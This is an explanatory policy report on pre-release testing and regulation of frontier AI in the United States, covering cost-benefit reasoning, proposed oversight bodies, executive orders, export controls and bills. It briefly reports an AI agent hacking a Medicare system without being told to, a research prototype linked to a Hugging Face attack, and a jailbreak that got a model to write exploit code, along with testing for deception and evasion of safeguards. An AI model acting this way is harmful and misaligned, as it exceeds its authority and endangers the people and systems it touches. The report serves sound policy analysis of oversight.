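Suppose a 30-day test would cost a developer $200 million in delay. Without the test, its model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion. The developer would bear 5% of this, or $50 million, through lawsuits and lost business. If testing halves the chance of disaster, it saves the developer $25 million and society as a whole $500 million. The developer won't spend $200 million to save $25 million, so it skips a test that would save society $300 million more than it costs.

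These figures are invented, and changing one of them can change the answer:

| Change to the example | Expected saving for the developer | Expected saving for society | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million | $500 million | The test is worthwhile, but the developer skips it |
| Testing cuts the chance of disaster by only a tenth | $5 million | $100 million | The test is not worthwhile |
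| The chance of disaster is 0.1% | $2.5 million | $50 million | The test is not worthwhile |
| The developer bears half the damage | $250 million | $500 million | The developer tests without a law |
| The delay costs only $20 million | $25 million | $500 million | The developer tests without a law |

With the other figures unchanged, the test is not worth its $200 million cost if it cuts the chance of disaster by less than a fifth, because a fifth of $1 billion is $200 million.

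The real figures are uncertain. No AI model has caused a $100 billion disaster, so there is no record to use in estimating the chance of one. Counting the flaws testers find doesn't show how many disasters testing prevents. The developer's share of the damage is also uncertain, and may be well above 5% for a company whose customers include banks and governments. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release without any law requiring it, which suggests that at least one developer considers more than short-term sales.

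Society's loss from a delay may also differ from the developer's. If customers spend $150 million of the $200 million on a rival's similar model instead, the developer loses that money but society loses much less. Each developer would lose less if a law made its rivals wait too. But customers who cannot find a good substitute lose a month of using the model, and the developer's accounts don't show what that was worth to them.

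Testing saves money only if somebody acts on the result. If a developer finds a dangerous ability, the delay to fix it may cost a further $300 million, which gives the developer the same reason to skip the repair as it had to skip the test. The economic argument therefore supports requiring developers both to test and to show the result to someone outside the company, who should perhaps also be able to stop the release.

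### Banks, medicines and aircraft

Supporters of compulsory AI testing often point to industries that already require testing, such as banking. In a bank stress test, supervisors imagine a severe recession and work out whether each large bank would still have enough capital. The supervisors choose the scenario and apply it to every bank, and a bank that falls short has to act. These features would be useful in AI testing, but bank supervisors also have decades of data on loan losses. They can measure both the problem and the remedy in money, whereas holding a larger reserve wouldn't make a developer's model less able to write exploits.

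Drug approval requires a company to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. This suits a product whose maker knows the most about it, and trials that measure how much AI helps people with biology already borrow its methods. But a developer can upgrade its model every few weeks, whereas a medicine stays the same after approval. The patients in a drug trial also resemble those who will take the medicine later, while attackers look for uses of a model that the testers missed. Regulators approve a medicine for particular illnesses, and a general-purpose model has no such list of uses. The case for testing AI is stronger in one way, because the victims of an AI-enabled attack had no choice, while a medicine mostly endangers patients who have chosen to take it.

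Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the comparison with aircraft. According to Coin Insider, he wants mandatory outside audits of models above a certain level of computing power. The audits would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed or reverse its release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wants a federal agency to have the power, from its first day, to block releases.

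Aircraft can kill people on the ground as well as passengers, and regulators can stop a whole fleet from flying after a crash. Amodei's proposed power to reverse a release would similarly let regulators withdraw a model that runs on its developer's computers, but it would come too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Aircraft engineers can also calculate the load on a wing and bend one until it breaks, while AI testers have no comparable theory of how models fail.

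Aviation also shows the risk of a regulator depending on a company's expertise. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency without enough experts of its own could have the legal power to block a model but no independent way of deciding when to do so.

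### A regulator paid for by the industry

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, licenses them and watches for market manipulation. Its members' fees fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

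Under Hassabis's plan, a model would count as frontier if it scored above set thresholds on the body's benchmarks, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Models below the thresholds would be exempt. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

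Industry funding would help such a body pay for scarce experts and computing power, and its rules could change faster than legislation. But while it remained voluntary, Hassabis's body would lack FINRA's power over its members. A broker that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA, and expulsion can end its business. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can upset one without losing much of its income, while a body that depended on five or six AI companies would risk losing a much larger share.

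Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to companies paying the agencies that rate their debt, a system that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They want to keep AI companies' money away from whoever defines "safe" and let it pay for shared testing tools instead. Developers would also have to commit funding and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

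The new body would also need more secrecy than FINRA, because its evaluators might find a new way to attack a power station rather than a case of fraud. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, and his colleagues expect it to become a major target for spies. They want it to decide, before its first test, which results to publish, which to give only to the developer and which to classify.

### Bailey's order: test first, regulate later

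Bailey put testing ahead of regulation in his article of 30 September. He worries that self-improving models could end up in "a closed loop" that leaves society less able to intervene (Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*). He wants rigorous testing before and after deployment, so that people can still intervene effectively.

Bailey thinks a formal regulatory framework may well emerge over time, but writes that regulation is "not, in my view, the right place to start". The National also quotes his view that testing is neither an alternative to future regulation nor a complete solution. He expects tests to reveal unexpected behaviour, and wants regulators to learn from incidents and near misses before they decide where they can intervene.

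It makes sense to start testing before setting a pass mark, because a legislator who set one now would have to choose it before knowing which results predict harm, and might then struggle to change it. But starting with tests does not settle what to do about a developer that refuses to take part. Bailey warned in August that many countries had no procedures for managing the release of frontier models (The National, 2026). In September, AISI lost access to new American models for 17 days. A law could make testing compulsory by requiring developers to give testers access, without yet setting a pass mark. The harder decision about blocking releases could wait until later, which is close to the order Bailey recommends.

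### What opponents fear

Many opponents worry most about China. At the Senate hearing, Republican senator Joni Ernst said America must keep innovating to avoid falling behind, according to RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026). CAISI estimated this spring that one leading Chinese model was about eight months behind the best American ones, so a month's delay would use up an eighth of that lead. If customers worldwide switched to Chinese models during that delay, American law would have less influence over the models people use.

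The month's delay need not grow with each release, however, because a developer can train its next model while testers examine the current one. Hassabis's plan would also apply to Chinese models released in the United States, though it could not stop people elsewhere from downloading them. Kokotajlo suggested to the senators that slowing American development would also slow China's, which is plausible if Chinese companies are training their models on the answers of American ones. The China objection is therefore weak against a test with a firm deadline but much stronger against an approval process without one.

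Delay could also help attackers. A bank might need the new model to find flaws in its own systems while criminals are already using an older one. In the invented example, testing leaves society $300 million better off, but it would do more harm than good if defenders could have used the model to prevent more than $300 million of damage during those 30 days. A law could reduce this loss by letting hospitals, banks and software maintainers use the model during the test, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Somebody would still have to choose which organisations get access, and small ones could miss out again.

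Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who wants tougher rules for AI companies, distrusts regulation that those companies help to write. He told the hearing that they also wanted an exemption from antitrust law, which would let them cooperate in ways the law might otherwise forbid. Large developers already have lawyers and testing teams, so they could support expensive requirements that would ruin a smaller rival. Even under Hassabis's plan, developers would help design the first tests. Exempting less capable models protects most start-ups, but not one that is about to catch up with the leaders. But a voluntary scheme gives large developers at least as much influence, because they can threaten to leave.

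A government could also use a power to block releases for political ends. An administration might hold up a model because the developer's chief executive had criticised the president, or because officials disliked the model's answers about an election, and then cite a classified danger. The Trump administration's court fight with Anthropic this spring makes this concern more than theoretical. A good law could limit the grounds for blocking a model, require written reasons, allow an appeal to a court and let the release go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, though judges would find it hard to review secret evidence. Governments can also pressure developers without such a law, as the White House reportedly did when it asked them to withhold models from AISI. Clear legal limits might give companies more protection than they have now.

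A pass might also make people careless. Suppose testing halves the chance of disaster, but banks trust the result so much that they put off their own repairs, so a disaster would do twice the damage. The expected damage is back to $1 billion, and society has spent $200 million on the test. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying how a developer tests and monitors its models over time instead of certifying a single version on a single day. They also want early results to include a plain statement that confidence is provisional. Publishing what testers did not examine would help too, though a bank's managers may remember only that the model passed.

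### Making developers pay for the damage

Liability is another way to deal with harm to others. In the invented example, testing becomes worthwhile for the developer once it bears 40% of the damage, because half of that $400 million is the $200 million the test costs. The government wouldn't need to choose a test or approve a release.

In October Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would apply America's main anti-hacking law to AI agents. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. People or companies that knowingly ran an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused hacking damage. Murphy said executives could go to prison.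 Hawley predicted that developers who expected to pay would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

Other proposals would make it easier for victims to sue. An earlier bill from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin would classify AI systems as products, so people could bring product liability claims (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that developers and deployers should be strictly liable for deaths and serious injuries linked to an AI cyberattack, which means victims would not have to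 prove carelessness.

RedState objects that this is like making a carmaker pay for a bank robbery because the robbers drove away in one of its cars. The comparison is reasonable when a hacker misuses a model against its developer's wishes, but it fits the Medicare break-in badly because nobody had told the agent to hack anything. Bailey raised a related problem in his July speech. A person who employs a human agent is normally responsible for what the agent does within their instructions, and the agent is responsible for anything beyond them. An AI agent has no legal identity, so the person or company using it might be liable for all its actions. Bailey noted that users might then restrict their agents in ways that hold back innovation.

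Liability could cover models that developers use only internally, which testing before release would miss. But it works poorly for the largest disasters. A company worth $10 billion cannot pay for $100 billion of damage, so liability beyond what it can pay gives it no further reason to be careful. Victims may also be unable to show which model an attacker used, especially if the attacker worked for a foreign state and ran an open-weight model privately. And compensation cannot undo deaths caused by a failure of a hospital's computers.

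Enforcing a liability law also requires evidence of what the developer knew. If the law punished only actual knowledge, a developer could protect itself by not testing. Hawley and Murphy's "reason to know" standard makes avoiding tests riskier, but a court would still have to decide what a careful developer would have found. Required tests would give the court some evidence for that decision.

### Preparing for attacks that get through

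Researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more emphasis on societal resilience, or society's ability to withstand harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive.

For banks, resilience means patching faster, depending less on shared suppliers and restoring systems quickly after an attack. Bailey wants firms to be able to rebuild their systems from scratch, which is called "bare metal" recovery. These measures help against attacks that American testing might not have stopped, whether they come from a Chinese model, an open-weight model or a human hacker. They also help if the testers missed something.

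In the invented example, better defences that halved the damage from a disaster would save as much as a test that halved its probability. They would also reduce the value of testing. If the damage fell from $100 billion to $50 billion, the test would save $250 million, only slightly more than it costs. If the damage fell below $40 billion, the test would cost more than it saved. A country with strong defences could therefore reasonably require less testing than one whose banks run unpatched software.

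Building those defences takes years, though, and new models arrive every few months. Open-source maintainers are already far behind on the flaws Anthropic has reported to them. Relying on resilience also puts most of the burden on banks, hospitals and volunteers who did not create the danger, unless governments fund the work or make the developers pay for it.

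## What has the US government put in place?

From October 2023 to January 2025, the largest American developers were legally required to report safety test results to the government. President Biden imposed the requirement in Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Officials could read the results but could not stop a release. Companies that ran few tests had little to report. President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists the order as defunct.

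In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It was already working with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then spent nearly two years working with the government on pre-deployment testing. The agreements let government testers examine models themselves, whereas Biden's reporting requirement for developers gave officials only the results of the developers' own tests. However, developers are not legally required to sign an agreement.

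### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump set up a broader voluntary scheme with Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, to measure models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model still in development has reached that level. If it has, they can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

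The 30 days come before the release to those partners, and the public release may come later. For example, a developer that planned to give a model to ten banks on 1 March could give the government access from 30 January and release the model to the public in April.

The designation itself has very little effect. The developer chooses whether to come forward, "up to 30 days" could mean two days, and the order has no procedure for handling an alarming result. The threshold also concerns only hacking, so a model unusually good at helping people make biological weapons could fall outside the scheme.

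The Treasury shares responsibility for the scheme with the NSA and CISA. It also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, confirms them, ranks them by urgency and helps distribute patches. If three banks and an AI company all found the same flaw in a payment program, the clearinghouse could send the program's maker one report instead of four. The order also directs CISA to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

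Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet issued with the order, contrasts this approach with Biden's "top-down" regulation. The clause is narrower than a ban on licensing because it only prevents officials from using that section as their authority for a licensing system. Section 5 preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws.

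Trump had nearly signed a more demanding version of the order. A draft that Politico published on 22 May would have given the government 90 days with a covered model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Craig McDonogh, founder of the firm Ethicore Advisors, told PPC Land that Trump had planned to sign it in late May but delayed after the industry and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, objected. Both versions included the clearinghouse.

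The longer review would have given testers time to build some tests for an ability they had not expected. But leading developers now release new models every few months, so a 90-day review could take up much of the time before a model's successor arrives.

*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the order and a national security memorandum of 6 June as signs of greater caution from an administration that had at first given AI companies a relatively free hand. Within days, the government went much further than either document suggested.

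### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, says Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

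The restrictions also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls this a narrow jailbreak that mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic later gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including the much cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight completed it.

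Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the jailbreak was harmless, but it named the models, so the government could repeat the comparison. Officials have been much less specific. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that he said CAISI handles such assessments. He would not confirm or deny a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

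The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and said that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the licence requirements again (Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new BIS evaluation (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

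By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government had taken a model offline over safeguards that its own testers later praised. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

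### What legal power did the government use?

Lutnick used export-control law, which more often restricts the sale of goods such as advanced chips. He sent an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

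The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations** lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

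Neither ground depends on a model test, so Commerce did not have to show that Fable 5 had failed one, and Anthropic had no passing score to meet.

It is doubtful that the law reaches this far. Suppose a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco asks Fable 5 to check a program. If Anthropic released controlled technology to her, the law could treat this as a "deemed export" to Canada. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the model is "a considerable stretch", because she sees only the model's answer and not its weights, architecture or source code.

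BIS itself took a similar view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, which were still on its website in June. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now.

Commerce could reply that a model's answers reveal more than an ordinary program's output does, because a rival can collect millions of them and use them to train a copy. American agencies have accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the Harvard essay points out that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the deemed export rules exclude that version. Copying a frontier model's abilities may do more harm than copying one program, but the comparison still makes the government's reading harder to defend.

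The restrictions were also much broader than the stated risk. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, but the letter covered people such as a nurse in Norway and Anthropic's foreign staff in California. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

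Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June for the evidence behind his decision. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters did not need one. That may be right for section 744.22, but it leaves open whether Commerce could use section 4817 without the process the legislators described.

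Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his legal authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to decide the case.

### How voluntary is the system?

Anthropic faced export controls even though it had worked with the US government and AISI to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, notes that Anthropic had also given the government a preview of the model, and questions how voluntary the review is if export controls can follow anyway.

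On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI described this as a short-term step taken at the government's request. No public order required it, but OpenAI made the decision while its main rival's best models were still under export controls.

Kessler's testimony is the clearest evidence of pressure on companies to join the voluntary scheme in the June order. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the order. He was therefore presenting export controls as a possible consequence of not taking part.

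The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the result "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", created without explicit authority from Congress. The description fits the events of June well, when the government decided who could use two leading models and when. But it overstates the system as a whole, because a licensing regime would require every developer to apply before a release, and the government has not demanded that.

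The threat also has limits. It is strongest against a company that runs its own model and has many foreign customers. A developer that could verify nationality might keep its American customers during a ban, and a court might reject the legal theory. Export controls would be little use against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, and export rules exempt some widely published software. A ban also has drawbacks for the government. Axios reports that losing the two models hurt allies' cyber capabilities.

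A developer can therefore still legally refuse a government test, but the government might then intervene over its model. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a transparent process based on technical facts. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler expected more rules on frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

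### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about how the government would treat frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration did not publish the framework and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. A company outside the meeting could not easily find out what the government expected of it, even though it might soon have a model that crossed the threshold.

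On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) welcomes the administration's safety efforts but says the review of frontier models must be public.

The security reasons for classifying the benchmark apply much less to the review procedure. Without revealing any test questions, officials could publish how long a review lasts, who chooses the trusted partners and what a developer can do if it disagrees with a finding. Unless they do, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats developers with similar models alike, one of the things the House members asked about in June.

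The administration has reportedly extended the framework to open-weight models. The order did not exclude them, because it defines a covered frontier model by its hacking ability, not by how the developer distributes it. The extension makes sense, since a developer cannot recall published weights. But a "trusted partner" stage is harder to arrange for a model that its developer intends to release to everyone, and foreign developers have less reason to take part.

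### The White House accord

The framework concerns what the government can learn about a model before release. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord on what the companies themselves should do. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists the six as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among them.

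Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company also assesses whether the controls work.
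4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks use a similar arrangement, in which the people who take risks answer to others who check them. The controls apply during training, so they also cover models that a developer never releases. The June order could miss such models, including the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

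The promises are hard to enforce, however. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance, as the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. It also doesn't specify in detail what an auditor must examine. One auditor could spend months with a company's training records while another reviewed a few documents, and both companies could say they had kept their word.

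Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) raises the possibility in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use an existing law to enforce the public promises companies made in the accord. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive their customers, so it could pursue a company that advertised independent audits and never had one. It would find it much harder to pursue a company that hired a lenient auditor.

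The signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The administration has not done so, but in early October it created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, he has 120 days to recommend how the federal government should oversee the technology, so his deadline is around the end of January 2027.

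At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. It also planned a system for developers to notify the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and a committee that would bring in the Justice Department and the FTC. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. A notification system could shorten delays like those after the 2026 break-ins if developers notice the incidents themselves.

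The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the companies again. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took its place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates from the White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
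| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards, which is an awkward order. An auditor could use that month to criticise weak drafts, but a company could also choose an auditor who was unlikely to object. The timetable gives no date for a completed audit. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the same January dates for standards and board reviews.

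The December deadline may change little for Anthropic and OpenAI, since both already have outside evaluators working inside the company. These evaluators have widely different rights to see and publish evidence, but any of their agreements might count as independent assessment under the accord.

### Where each measure stands on the ladder

No current federal measure requires a developer to publish its test results, accept an outside check or give an agency access. Most leave testing voluntary. The export controls of June 2026 were the strictest measure because the government used them to take models off the market, but they did not require testing.

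| Measure | Who tests | Who sees the result | Can the government stop a release? | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023–25 | The developer | The government | No | Near a duty to test and publish, but with reports to officials only |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI | CAISI and the developer | No | Testing by choice |
| Order 14409 and its framework | Government agencies | The government, which shares results with developers "as appropriate" | Not under the order | Testing by choice |
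| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Nobody has to | The government did not publish its assessment | It did so after release, on disputed legal grounds | Government power over release |
| White House accord | The developer and an auditor it hires | The company's board | No | Testing by choice |

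## What would American bills and state laws require?

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires developers to test frontier models, though members of Congress have proposed several. The proposals differ most in who would do the testing and what would happen after a bad result. California and New York have passed laws that make developers assess and publish the risks of their models, but neither state requires a government test.

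| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | Warner's July bill | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, with the strictest duties only for the largest developers | Those very good at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health | "Covered" general-purpose models, under Commerce Department rules |
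| Who tests | Energy Department | The developer, with checks by a licensed private assessor | NSA | NSA |
| Time before release | No fixed period | None | At least 21 days | 30 days, plus up to 30 more |
| Risks that count | Loss of control, weapons, threats to infrastructure, deception, harm to civil liberties and jobs | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | National and economic security, public health and safety | Serious cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
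| Who can stop a release | Nobody, if the developer takes part | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Nobody, if the developer gives access | The NSA, until the developer follows its recommendations or time runs out |
| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day and prison for defying an emergency order | At least $100,000 a day | Not reported |
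| State law | No override | Overrides state rules on developers' disclosures, audits and incident reports | No override in the testing rules | Not reported |

### Bills that send models to the government

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the oldest of these bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over a model's code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that took part could release a model even if it did very badly in the tests.

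The results would mainly inform Congress. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and the options it develops could include nationalisation. This is close to Bailey's idea of testing first and regulating later, except that developers could not opt out. The bill leaves open whether a developer must wait for the tests to finish, so slow testing might delay a release or finish only after it.

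Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has two testing bills. The July bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would give the NSA a model and its weights at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then offer security guidance, which the developer could ignore. Operators of critical infrastructure could also use a secure NSA facility to test how an unreleased model affects their systems. For example, a bank could find out whether the model can break into its payment software while there is still time to fix the software.

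The penalties in Warner's July bill are weak. In the earlier invented example, a 30-day test cost a developer $200 million in delay. If the developer skipped the test and paid the minimum fine of $100,000 a day, the fines would take 2,000 days to reach that amount. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal minimum, they would take 200 days. Courts could impose larger fines. Warner's bill also gives an offender seven days after a warning to withdraw the model and hand it to the NSA, which is too late for an open-weight model because others could already have downloaded it.

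Warner's other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to a model. It appears to be the bill from Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, since AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors for the July bill. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the Safety Board bill by unanimous consent, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). One objection defeats such a request, so Cruz's objection is little evidence of how the whole Senate would vote.

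The American AI Security Act would give the government more control. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a model before its first release and again after any substantial change. MeriTalk reports that the developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

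The deadline protects developers from an endless review, but an understaffed NSA could let a dangerous model through. If five developers each made a substantial change every two months, the NSA would have to start 30 reviews a year. Two or three would be under way at any time if each took 30 days, and about five if each took 60.

### The FRONTIER Act's private assessors

In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It combined rules for frontier models with measures on jobs, fraud and research. In July they introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which covers one part of that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

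The FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI developers to hire a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, but it would not require a government test before release. The requirement would cover companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The assessor could see unredacted records and question staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the department at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first.

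The assessor would have to judge whether a developer has reduced the risk of catastrophe enough that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. There is no agreed way to make this judgment. The assessment would also cover models that a company uses only internally, so it could apply to a model like the research prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

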